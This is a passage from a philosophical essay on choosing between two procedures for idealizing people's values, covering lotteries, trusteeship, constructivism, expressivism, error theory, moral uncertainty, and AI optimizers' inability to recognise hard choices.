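If each self votes for her favourite, the terrorist and the banker tie with two votes each, and the conservationist gets one. Under the Borda count, where a first choice gets 2 points and a second choice gets 1, the conservationist's moderate life wins with 6 points, ahead of the banker with 5 and the terrorist with 4.

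Other sets of rankings will still produce ties. A better voting rule might solve that, but the actual Greenie would have little reason to care about the result. She could hardly work it out herself, and if someone told her, she would know that the winning side might have voted for incompatible reasons. Subjectivism was attractive because it connected a person's reasons to what she cares about, and this solution weakens that connection. The electorate is also hard to define. If S produces one ideal self and D another, the two may tie, and adding a second version of S would break the tie for no good reason.

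The trusteeship solution lets the actual person choose among her possible ideal selves. She should do whatever her chosen self wants, where the chosen self is the one she would choose to become if she were aware of them all. That self acts as a trustee, using its own judgement about her interests instead of following her present wishes. People make a similar choice when they pick a role model, or turn down a job because they dislike the person it would make them.

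The main objection is that this returns authority to the person whose confusion was the reason for idealizing. A defender can reply that idealization has already excluded the selves that rest on ignorance or incoherence, so the person can only choose among good candidates. A second objection is that she could switch selves whenever she liked without making a mistake. But once she has chosen one and begun to follow its advice, her circumstances and commitments have changed, and the ideal selves available to her later will take into account what she would lose by switching.

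Trusteeship works only if there is a fact about which ideal self a person would choose. I doubt there is, because she would have to be aware of all her ideal selves at once, which is itself highly idealized, and her choice might depend on which one she met first. To find out whether Fred would choose his S self or his D self, a builder would need a third procedure to introduce him to both. Even then, if Fred chose one and Steve the other, a theory about how each person should live would not settle which procedure the builder should use for everybody.

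A coin toss would be simpler. It is a sensible way to choose between two equally appealing breakfast cereals, but it seems a flippant way to choose a life. What Greenie should do today depends on what she should do this year, which depends on the kind of life she should lead, so choosing that life by coin toss would indirectly settle most of her other choices. Under trusteeship, she chooses an ideal self for its own appeal, so the result is less alien to her. But trusteeship also leaves her completely free to choose among her ideal selves, and that freedom seems to include tossing a coin. If the toss is wrong, it is because she wastes an opportunity to decide who to be, not because she fails to follow the best self.

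### Deciding which hypothetical self to heed

Trusteeship takes the list of ideal selves for granted, but a more sceptical subjectivist can ask where the standard for being ideal comes from. If everyone has the same standard, such as full information, an ideal self would have a mind very unlike a human one. Suppose a version of Fred with a brain the size of a galaxy wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines, and can explain their appeal only by comparing it to abstract jazz. Fred can't tell whether this being has seen something precious he missed or has gone astray. Full information would also leave the conflicts between his values unsettled.

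The standard might instead come from Fred's present attitudes to idealization, but he may be torn about those as well. If those attitudes were beyond question, he could never reject a procedure for destroying something he cherishes. If the standard comes from the attitudes he would have *after* being idealized, almost any process can meet it, since a person brainwashed by a machine into wanting only paper clips will probably endorse the brainwashing.

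More checking doesn't remove the difficulty. If ten copies of Fred spend a thousand years approving each step in his reasoning, one can always ask why the procedure doesn't use a hundred copies or a million years.

One response is that idealized selves are only advisers, and a person must decide for himself which to heed. On this view, he partly creates his standard by choosing, as existentialists thought. Even if every procedure produced the same ideal self, he could reject it. If Fred learned that all his ideal selves were villains, he could treat this as an alarming fact about himself and refuse to follow them. This view leaves more to his choice than trusteeship, which lets him choose his trustee but requires him to accept one of the candidates. It also leaves more to his choice than Chang's account of commitment, which applies only to parity.

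Fred's ideal selves can be useful advisers even when they disagree. If hardly any of them would spend his life eating bricks, that is a good reason for him not to. He might also trust all of them more than he trusts himself. If not idealizing at all would score −2 on both valuations, then a lottery between S and D would give a better result on both, whichever procedure it selected. But whoever sets the candidates and the odds has already decided which selves to listen to and how much weight to give them, and the builder would still have to choose to abide by the result.

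### Constructivism and relativism

Constructivists hold that moral truths are whatever follows from correct reasoning within some standpoint. Whether the standpoint settles the choice between S and D depends on how much it contains and on who shares it.

Kantian constructivists think that the same principles follow from the standpoint of every rational agent. If S and D led people to different principles, at least one procedure would have gone wrong and the builder would be uncertain which, so a lottery would make no more sense than it does for a realist. Humean constructivists start from each person's own values, so a person's standpoint determines which procedure is right only if those values include a view about how to revise them. If Fred believes he should test his opinions against other people's, D is the right procedure for him. If he has no such belief, and none follows from his other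 values, it is indeterminate which procedure is right for him.

Constantinescu mentions a social form of constructivism, which grounds moral properties in the practices of rational agents who negotiate rules for how to treat one another. D closely resembles this negotiation, whereas S could at best predict its outcome. A builder who accepts this view should prefer D, since a lottery would only add a chance of using S instead. But two versions of D with different rules of debate might reach different results, so she might still have to choose between them.

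Relativists hold that moral claims are true or false only relative to a standpoint, such as a person's or a culture's. S may be better relative to Fred's standpoint and D better relative to Steve's, with no uncertainty or indeterminacy in either case. The builder's own standpoint may settle the choice for her, but that gives Steve no reason to accept it.

This leaves conflicts between people, for which a lottery may be more suitable. Suppose that S is better relative to the standpoints of 60 people out of 100, and D is better relative to the other 40. If the builder draws one person at random and follows that person's standpoint, everyone has the same 1% chance of deciding. The builder then chooses S with 60% probability and D with 40%, so the result suits 52 people on average, whereas a majority vote would suit 60. Someone who cares a lot about equal chances may still prefer the lottery,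 but for a relativist that judgement is also true only relative to a standpoint.

### Expressivism and degrees of certainty

Expressivists think moral statements express attitudes such as desires or plans, not beliefs about moral facts. On this view, a builder who calls S better is expressing something like a preference for S. People are also unsure about moral questions, and expressivists want to explain that uncertainty, but this is difficult.

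MacAskill and colleagues explain the difficulty by separating how certain someone is of a moral judgement from how important she thinks its subject is. A builder could have low confidence that fidelity matters enormously and high confidence that correction matters moderately. A belief can represent both certainty and importance because its strength is separate from its content. A desire seems to have only one strength, so if that represents importance, nothing is left to represent certainty.

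The expected-value argument requires both credences and values. If the builder has 60% credence in v1, S has an expected value of 6, the same as a procedure she is certain is worth 6. But if she learned that v1 was correct, the value of S would rise to 10, while the other procedure would still be worth 6. A desire of strength 6 for each procedure would not capture this difference.

One repair is to measure certainty by how well a judgement resists new information. But a person can be very sure of her current opinion and still change it whenever she reads a newspaper. Another repair uses desires about desires. The strength of Mary's desire to keep her promises represents how important she thinks promises are, and the strength of her desire to *have* that desire represents her certainty. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a demon who will harm your family unless you desire to keep your promises.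 You would then badly want to have that desire, but you might be no more certain that promises matter morally. They add that desires have no natural maximum that could represent complete certainty.

James Lenman combines desire with belief. On his account, someone who wonders whether lying is wrong is wondering whether an improved version of herself would disapprove of it. Her certainty is how strongly she believes something about what the improved self would think, and importance is how strongly that self would disapprove. MacAskill and colleagues object that she might also doubt whether the improved self's approval is a good sign of rightness, and that Lenman's account can't represent this doubt. The builder has this doubt, since S and D are two ways of specifying an improved self. On Lenman's account, she could assign probabilities to what people would want after S, but not to S being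 the right procedure.

Michael Ridge makes moral certainty depend partly on how strongly a person desires to follow her ideal adviser, relative to her other desires. MacAskill and colleagues reply that she could then become less certain about morality by falling in love. For example, if her desire to follow the adviser has strength 6 and her other desires average 3, the ratio is 2. If love raises that average to 6, the ratio falls to 1, although she has learned nothing about morality. Using the absolute strength of the desire avoids this problem, but depression could then destroy her moral certainty by weakening all her desires.

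Andrew Sepielli has proposed another account, based on Mark Schroeder's theory that to think an act wrong is to be *for* blaming people for it. On this account, how strongly one is for blaming someone can vary separately from how severe the blame would be. Krister Bykvist had criticized this approach in earlier work with Jonas Olson. Bykvist, MacAskill and Toby Ord think that accommodating moral uncertainty is surprisingly difficult for non-cognitivists, the wider group that includes expressivists, but perhaps not impossible.

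If one of these repairs works, an expressivist can use the expected-value argument as a realist does. If none works, she can't calculate the expected moral value of S or D, but this does little to support a lottery, because she can still assign ordinary probabilities to each procedure's results and ask which results she favours. If she favours S on balance, she has no evident reason to give D an even chance. A coin toss becomes attractive only if her attitudes are evenly balanced, or if she also favours something about the draw itself.

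Expressivists have trouble with indeterminacy as well. Baima (2014) argues that they, unlike those who treat moral judgements as beliefs, cannot account for vagueness in ethics. Gamester (2025), in *Expressivism and moral vagueness*, agrees that there is a problem but thinks expressivists can solve it by understanding indeterminacy in terms of resistance to inquiry. An expressivist builder might then treat the choice between S and D as indeterminate if she thought no inquiry could settle it. She would still need a rule for acting, and expressivism would not obviously favour Williams's rule over the others.

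### Error theory

Error theorists think that moral claims purport to describe moral facts and that there are no such facts. On their view, it is false that S is morally better than D, that D is morally better than S, or that they are equally good. Strictly speaking, this makes S and D incomparable. But error theorists also deny that fidelity or correction is a moral merit, so their view implies that there is no moral reason for or against holding a lottery.

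She can still consider what people want, unless she rejects reasons of every kind. Suppose two factions each value their favoured procedure at 10 and the other at 0, and fighting over the choice would reduce the value each receives by 2. If the stronger faction has an 80% chance of winning, it expects 8 − 2 = 6 from a fight, and the weaker expects 2 − 2 = 0. The stronger faction would refuse an even lottery, which is worth only 5 to it. But both would prefer a lottery that gave the stronger faction's procedure a 70% chance, which is worth 7 to the stronger faction and 3 to the weaker.

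These odds reflect bargaining power rather than fairness. An error theorist could also favour an even draw if she expected people to resent anything else, without thinking their resentment morally justified. Even if the lottery has no moral standing, it may use fewer resources than a fight and be easier to enforce.

### Verdicts by view

An asterisk marks an inference from the view. The other entries reflect arguments that philosophers have made.

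| View | Likely condition when S and D disagree | Verdict on a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Realism, with a determinate answer | Uncertainty* | Mistaken unless the expected values tie* |
| Realism, with moral vagueness | Indeterminacy | Not best under Williams's rule* |
| Realism, with parity | Parity* | Commit or drift instead, according to Chang |
| Idealizing subjectivism | Indeterminacy or incomparability among ideal selves | Unsatisfactory for so large a choice |
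| Subjectivism with existentialist choice | No answer until someone decides* | Permitted, but the chooser must decide to heed the result* |
| Kantian constructivism | Uncertainty* | Mistaken unless the expected values tie* |
| Humean constructivism | Indeterminacy where a person's values don't settle the procedure* | Depends on the rule for indeterminacy* |
| Relativism | Conflict between standpoints* | May be fair, relative to standpoints that value equal chances* |
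| Expressivism | Uncertainty, if a repair succeeds | As for realism if so; otherwise useful mainly when attitudes balance* |
| Error theory | No moral ranking* | Neither right nor wrong, but possibly useful* |

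## How to choose when the kind of case is itself unclear

A builder can use the verdicts in that table only if she knows which metaethical view is true and which condition holds between S and D, and she may well know neither. Her ignorance matters because tossing a coin is merely pointless when S and D are equal but can be a mistake under uncertainty, and the two cases may look the same to her.

### Why the conditions are hard to tell apart

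Vague evidence can produce the same hesitation as parity. Suppose one valuation is right, but the builder can say only that her credence in v1 lies between 0.3 and 0.7, so she can't rank S and D. She can't rank S+ and D either, because S+ is worth 4 points against D's 7 at the bottom of her range, and 8 against D's 3 at the top. S would have to improve by more than four points on each valuation to beat D across the whole range. Her preferences fail the small-improvement test just as they would under parity, although either S or D is ten points better than the other.

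People's choices don't settle which kind of case they faced. Wang points out that someone who goes to Lisbon instead of Barcelona may have preferred Lisbon all along, picked it arbitrarily between incommensurable options, or started without a preference and formed one by deliberating. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, makes a similar point about Chang's theory. Someone who commits to tennis over soccer when the two are on a par will choose tennis again next time, so it looks as if she had always preferred it. If she drifts into tennis without committing, she may play soccer next time, so it looks as if she were indifferent.

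Offering a small reward could distinguish some of these cases. An indifferent player should switch sports for a dollar, while a drifter may not. But a player with vague beliefs about which sport she would enjoy more may also not switch, so the offer can't distinguish her from the drifter.

Asking people directly is not much easier. A survey could offer "incommensurable" as an answer alongside "equally good", but Wang doubts that ordinary respondents could reliably tell incommensurability from their own uncertainty. A small panel of trained philosophers might do better, but it would not represent the people whose values are at stake.

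### What the available tests can separate

One way to test whether a question is hard because of ignorance is to imagine knowing all the relevant facts. *Vagueness Without Ignorance* considers whether a glass that is two-thirds full is "pretty full". Even someone who knew all the relevant facts would not want to answer yes or no, which suggests that her reluctance has nothing to do with ignorance. Wang applies the same test to Sartre's student, who could know exactly how much he would contribute to the Free French and how his mother would fare without him, and still find the choice hard.

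The test depends on what counts as a relevant fact. An epistemicist thinks that "pretty full" has a sharp boundary, so someone who knew everything would know where it lay and would answer at once. The test therefore gives a clear result only to people who have already rejected epistemicism. It is also hard to apply to S and D, because the imagined chooser is a fully informed version of the builder, and the builder would need a procedure for idealizing herself to find out what that chooser would say.

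Even if the test rules out ignorance, it doesn't distinguish between indeterminacy, incomparability and parity. Chang's argument from stipulation is meant to separate vagueness from parity, but Williams's cases cast doubt on whether it does. Chang also argues that sorbet and pie are comparable, because a thimbleful of sorbet is plainly worse than a slice of pie. But MacAskill and colleagues describe a "mild" form of incomparability that also allows such comparisons. Becoming an outstanding clarinettist can be better than becoming a mediocre philosopher, even if no comparative relation holds between being an excellent clarinettist and being an excellent philosopher. Chang's example therefore rules out only radical incomparability, which allows no trade-offs between the two kinds of value.

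Villiger suggests looking for structural signs of parity instead:

- The values differ in kind, not only in degree.
- Neither option is at least as good in every relevant respect.
- Several explanations fit the person's choices equally well.

S and D show the first two signs, and evidence about how people choose between them would probably show the third. But all three signs would also appear if v1 were the right standard and nobody knew it. Villiger claims only that the signs could indicate *potential* cases of parity, and that seems right.

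### Wang's Identification Problem

Wang argues that AI agents designed as optimizers can't classify the case for the builder, and calls this the Identification Problem.

Such agents usually handle several objectives in one of two ways. One is to combine them into a single score. A self-driving car's planner, for example, adds up weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress and other aims, and picks the path with the best score. Engineers set the weights by testing them in scenarios, and nobody claims that the weights express a considered ethical judgement. With a single score, one option must score higher or the two must tie, so no choice of weights can represent them as incommensurable. If the weight on fidelity is 0.6, S scores 6 and D scores 4, and if the weight is 0.5, both score 5.

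The other method, Pareto optimization, lists every option that can't be improved in one respect without a loss in another. Wang's example is a study that simulated hundreds of policies for allocating livers for transplant in the United States. It plotted deaths against regional inequality and other outcomes, which showed that some policies were worse in every respect, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers. Given S, S+ and D, the method would discard S and keep S+ and D. But it would keep both whether they were incommensurable, exactly equal, or one was clearly better overall. For example, it would keep both preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, since each gives something the other doesn't, even though the choice between them is easy.

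A large language model can generate text saying that a choice is hard and explaining why. Wang thinks this doesn't count as identifying a hard choice, because the model is predicting text and playing the part of a decision-maker, not weighing objectives of its own. This is debatable for models that act through software, and Wang grants for the sake of argument that they make decisions. But the studies of their choices that Wang reviews either assume that the model always prefers one option or is indifferent, or they examine conflicts between principles, which are not the same as incommensurability.

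Policy entropy, which measures how evenly a system spreads its probabilities over the available actions, is not a reliable sign of a hard choice. With two actions, entropy is highest, at 1 bit, when each has a probability of 50%, and it falls to about 0.47 bits when the probabilities are 10% and 90%. Wang argues that a system can also spread its probabilities evenly because it lacks information or because the options are equal. Entropy can also be low in a hard choice. If a system's training data came from people who had committed to fidelity, it might choose S 90% of the time even though S and D were on a par.

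Wang worries that building an exact weighting of people's values into an AI misrepresents those values if no exact weighting is correct. Wang also worries that an AI that learns from choices may mistake an arbitrary pick for a preference. That mistake could also occur within S and D, since either procedure might have to infer people's starting values partly from what they have done.

### An ensemble that must agree

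Wang's proposed solution draws on a theory by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, on which two options are incommensurable if it is permissible to prefer either one. They compare a conflicted person to a jury, with one juror for each permissible way of ranking the options. Wang would build an AI with a set of reward models, each weighting the objectives slightly differently. If all the models score the same option highest, the AI prefers it. If they all score the options equally, it is indifferent. If their rankings conflict, it treats the choice as hard.

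Suppose three models weight fidelity at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. S scores 4, 5 and 6 on them, and D scores 6, 5 and 4, so the models conflict. S+, the slightly improved version of S, scores 5, 6 and 7 and still loses to D on the first model. If S and D were equal, this small improvement would settle the choice, but here the conflict remains. Improving S by three points on both valuations would end it, because S would then score 7, 8 and 9 and beat D on every model.

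Nobody appears to have tested this design, and Wang offers it only as a conceptual sketch. Its results also depend on which weights the designer allows. Too narrow a range will make hard choices look easy, and too wide a range will make nearly every choice look hard. In the example above, too wide a range would include some model that puts enough weight on cake to give a different answer from the rest.

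The same ensemble could represent uncertainty, which is a deeper problem for the builder. Engineers who practise robust optimization also use a range of weights, but they assume that one unknown set is correct, whereas Wang assumes that no set is uniquely correct. The calculations could be identical, so a conflict among the models can't show which assumption is true. It also can't distinguish parity from incomparability, because Wang's definition of a hard choice covers both. The ensemble is therefore more useful for applying a judgement about the kind of case than for reaching one.

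### Whether to wait for more evidence

If there is a right valuation and the builder's credence in v1 is 0.6, she expects 6 points from S. Learning the right valuation would guarantee her 10, so it is worth up to 4 points. If she thinks there is only a 50% chance that any fact settles the matter, trying to learn it is worth up to 2 points in advance, because there may be nothing to learn.

Realistic research is worth less. Suppose that, if there is a right valuation, a year-long study would identify it with 80% reliability. Following the study's result would then raise her expected score from 6 to 8. At even odds that there is a right valuation, the study adds 1 point in expectation. If a year's delay lowers her score by 1 point on both valuations, whether or not either is right, she should wait only if she thinks it more likely than not that there is a right valuation.

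As Villiger describes it, the general rule is to stop searching when the best option found so far is worth more than continuing to search. People can rarely calculate this exactly, but they can learn roughly when to stop by trying longer and shorter searches. Someone who often spends an hour looking for a film and then picks one of the first suggestions learns to stop earlier. The builder can't learn this way because she chooses a procedure only once, and experience from smaller decisions may not transfer.

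She can still learn something about the kind of case from a failed search. Suppose that if a right valuation existed, she would have a 70% chance of finding it in ten years of work. If she began at even odds that it exists and found nothing, that probability would fall to 0.15/(0.15 + 0.5), or about 23%. Learning the truth would then be worth less than 1 point, and further delay would be harder to justify. This result depends on the 70%, though, and someone who thinks moral questions take centuries to answer would learn very little from ten unsuccessful years.

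If S and D are on a par, better research may not change that. Villiger argues that even an AI that draws correct conclusions from all the available data can't determine the rational choice between options on a par. Conversation with it might help a person find something to commit to, but the person must make the commitment. Time can still be useful under parity, because the people affected could deliberate about what they want to stand for, and engineers could look for a hybrid that does well on both valuations. Neither activity requires a hidden fact, so a builder who doubts that one exists should probably spend any delay on these instead of on gathering more evidence about v1 and v2.

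### An argument that S is the safer choice

Eventually she has to choose without knowing which kind of case she faces. The following argument is an inference from the earlier results, not taken from the literature. Suppose the probability that some fact settles the matter is 0.5, and that if one does, v1 is right with probability 0.6.

| Choice | Expected value if there is a fact | Status if there is no fact |
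|---|---|---|
| S | 6 | Permitted |
| D | 4 | Permitted |
| Even lottery | 5 | Permitted on some views, forbidden on others |

If there is a fact, she expects one point more from S than from the lottery. If there isn't, she does nothing wrong by running S, whereas the lottery is permissible only on some views about incomparability. S therefore seems safer. The argument would be the same if she thought a fact only 5% likely instead of 50%, but it depends on her evidence leaning towards v1. If her evidence leaned towards v2, D would be the safer choice, and if it were balanced, the argument would favour neither S nor D.

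The argument does not show that S is safer than a good hybrid. The hybrid would be worth more than S if there were a fact of the matter, and if there were none, only views that forbid compromise would rule it out.

Its general form can also be challenged. MacAskill's doctoral thesis, *Normative Uncertainty* (2014), discusses a similar argument by the philosopher Jacob Ross for ignoring nihilism, the view that nothing is better or worse than anything else. Ross reasoned that if one theory favours an option and nihilism gives no reason against it, the option is the rational choice. MacAskill objects that the underlying principle treats a theory that doesn't rank the options as if it ranked them equally.

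He shows the difference with three possible populations. A and C contain the same people, who are much better off on average in C, and B contains entirely different people. The chooser has 99% credence in a theory that ranks C far above A but can't rank either against B. She has 1% credence in a theory that ranks A slightly above B and B slightly above C. On Ross's principle, she should choose A over B and B over C, because only the less likely theory ranks those pairs. She then couldn't consistently choose C over A, though she is almost sure that C is better and far more is at stake if it is.

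This can't happen with S and D as long as the same two valuations matter whether or not there is a fact. An option that beats another on both valuations also has the higher expected value at any credence. So the ranking she would use if there were a fact (S, then the lottery, then D) never contradicts a ranking she would accept if there weren't. The rankings could conflict if some further merit counted only when there is no fact, and the fairness of a public draw might be such a merit.

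Suppose a rule requires a draw whenever no fact favours either side, and breaking the rule is as bad as losing u points. At even odds, choosing S gains 1 point half the time and loses u points the other half, so the lottery is better if u is greater than 1. Williams's rule Randomize doesn't require a draw, but it still conflicts with the argument, since a builder who reasons her way to S isn't choosing at random. However, S is one of the choices the rule might produce, and in a one-off decision it is hard to say what she did wrong by choosing it.

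A more serious objection is that her evidence may be too imprecise to favour S. If her credence in v1, supposing there is a fact, runs from 0.3 to 0.7, S is no longer safer, and the worst-case rule favours the lottery. Such imprecision seems quite likely, given how little anyone knows about the merits of S and D.

### Infectious incomparability

The argument also assumes that the builder can compare S with the lottery across both possibilities, and MacAskill explains in his thesis why this is difficult. If an option's value is undefined under one theory, its expected value is undefined too. For S, the sum would be 0.5 × 6 plus 0.5 times an undefined value. Reducing the second probability to 0.1% doesn't help, because the sum still includes an undefined value. MacAskill calls this infectious incomparability, and since hardly anyone can be certain that all values are comparable, it could make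 almost every calculation of this kind undefined.

A natural repair, much like Hare's Prospectism, is to call one option better than another only if it has higher expected value however one fills in the missing rankings. MacAskill tests this on Terry, who can save a billion people and has 99% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in nihilism. One way of filling in nihilism makes letting them die better by the value of a trillion lives. At 1% credence, that is worth ten billion lives in expectation, which outweighs the nearly one billion in favor of saving them. Saving them is therefore not better on every way of filling in the rankings, so the repair permits Terry to let them die.

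MacAskill replies by changing the order of the steps. Terry should first work out what she may do under each theory, using an account of how to act when options can't be ranked. Utilitarianism requires her to save the billion. Nihilism supplies no ranking, so either choice is permissible. She then combines these verdicts, and since one requires saving the billion and the other doesn't forbid it, she should save them. By the same reasoning, the builder should run S, because she ought to do so if there is a fact and may do so if there isn't.

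He suspects that only defenders of what he calls permissive accounts can give this reply. These accounts allow a person to choose A over B, B over C and C over A when she meets the pairs separately. On "hard-line" accounts, she must fill in the missing rankings once and keep to the result, so her arbitrary first choice still determines what she should do. Chang's theory appears to be permissive, since it allows people to change direction at a loss. Williams's looks hard-line, because each choice rules out sharpenings and so limits the next. A builder who accepts Williams's theory may therefore be unable to use the reply.

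MacAskill and colleagues later gave a different answer. They still fill in the missing rankings, but for radical incomparability they rescale each result so that its scores are spread as widely as those of the other theories. This keeps an arbitrary score of a trillion from outweighing everything else. In their example, someone has 99.99% credence in utilitarianism and 0.01% in a view on which no two people's wellbeing can be compared. Suppose the second view is filled in so that it ranks preventing one person's headache above saving a hundred others' lives. After rescaling, the difference in score between these options is about as large under one theory as under the other, so she should follow utilitarianism, the far more probable theory, and save the lives.

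This answer is less favourable to S in the case of S and D. Suppose the possible fillings are different weightings of fidelity and correction. The weighting that is worst for S gives correction all the weight, so S scores 0, while the lottery scores 5 on every weighting. If q is the probability that there is a fact, S is worth 6q, which is more than 5 only if q is above five sixths. If incomparability is mild, so that the weight on fidelity must lie between 0.4 and 0.6, S scores at least 4 and is worth at least 6q + 4(1 − q), which is more than 5 only if q is above one half.

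| How the builder treats the possibility of no fact | Probability of a fact needed for S to beat the lottery |
|---|---|
| Leaves the value undefined | No probability short of certainty is enough |
| Asks first what is permitted | Any probability above zero |
| Fills in fidelity weights from 0.4 to 0.6 | Above one half |
| Fills in fidelity weights from 0 to 1 | Above five sixths |

At even odds, S clearly beats the lottery only if she first asks what is permitted. The drawback of that method is that a 1% chance that there is a fact can decide the matter. This seems acceptable if she loses nothing by running S when there is no fact, but much less so if fairness is at stake. Methods that fill in the missing rankings avoid this problem, but they treat an absent ranking almost as if it were an unknown one that might go against S. A builder who believes that S and D are incomparable has little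 reason to accept that. Even if she does, the lottery never beats S, because some permitted weighting always favours S.
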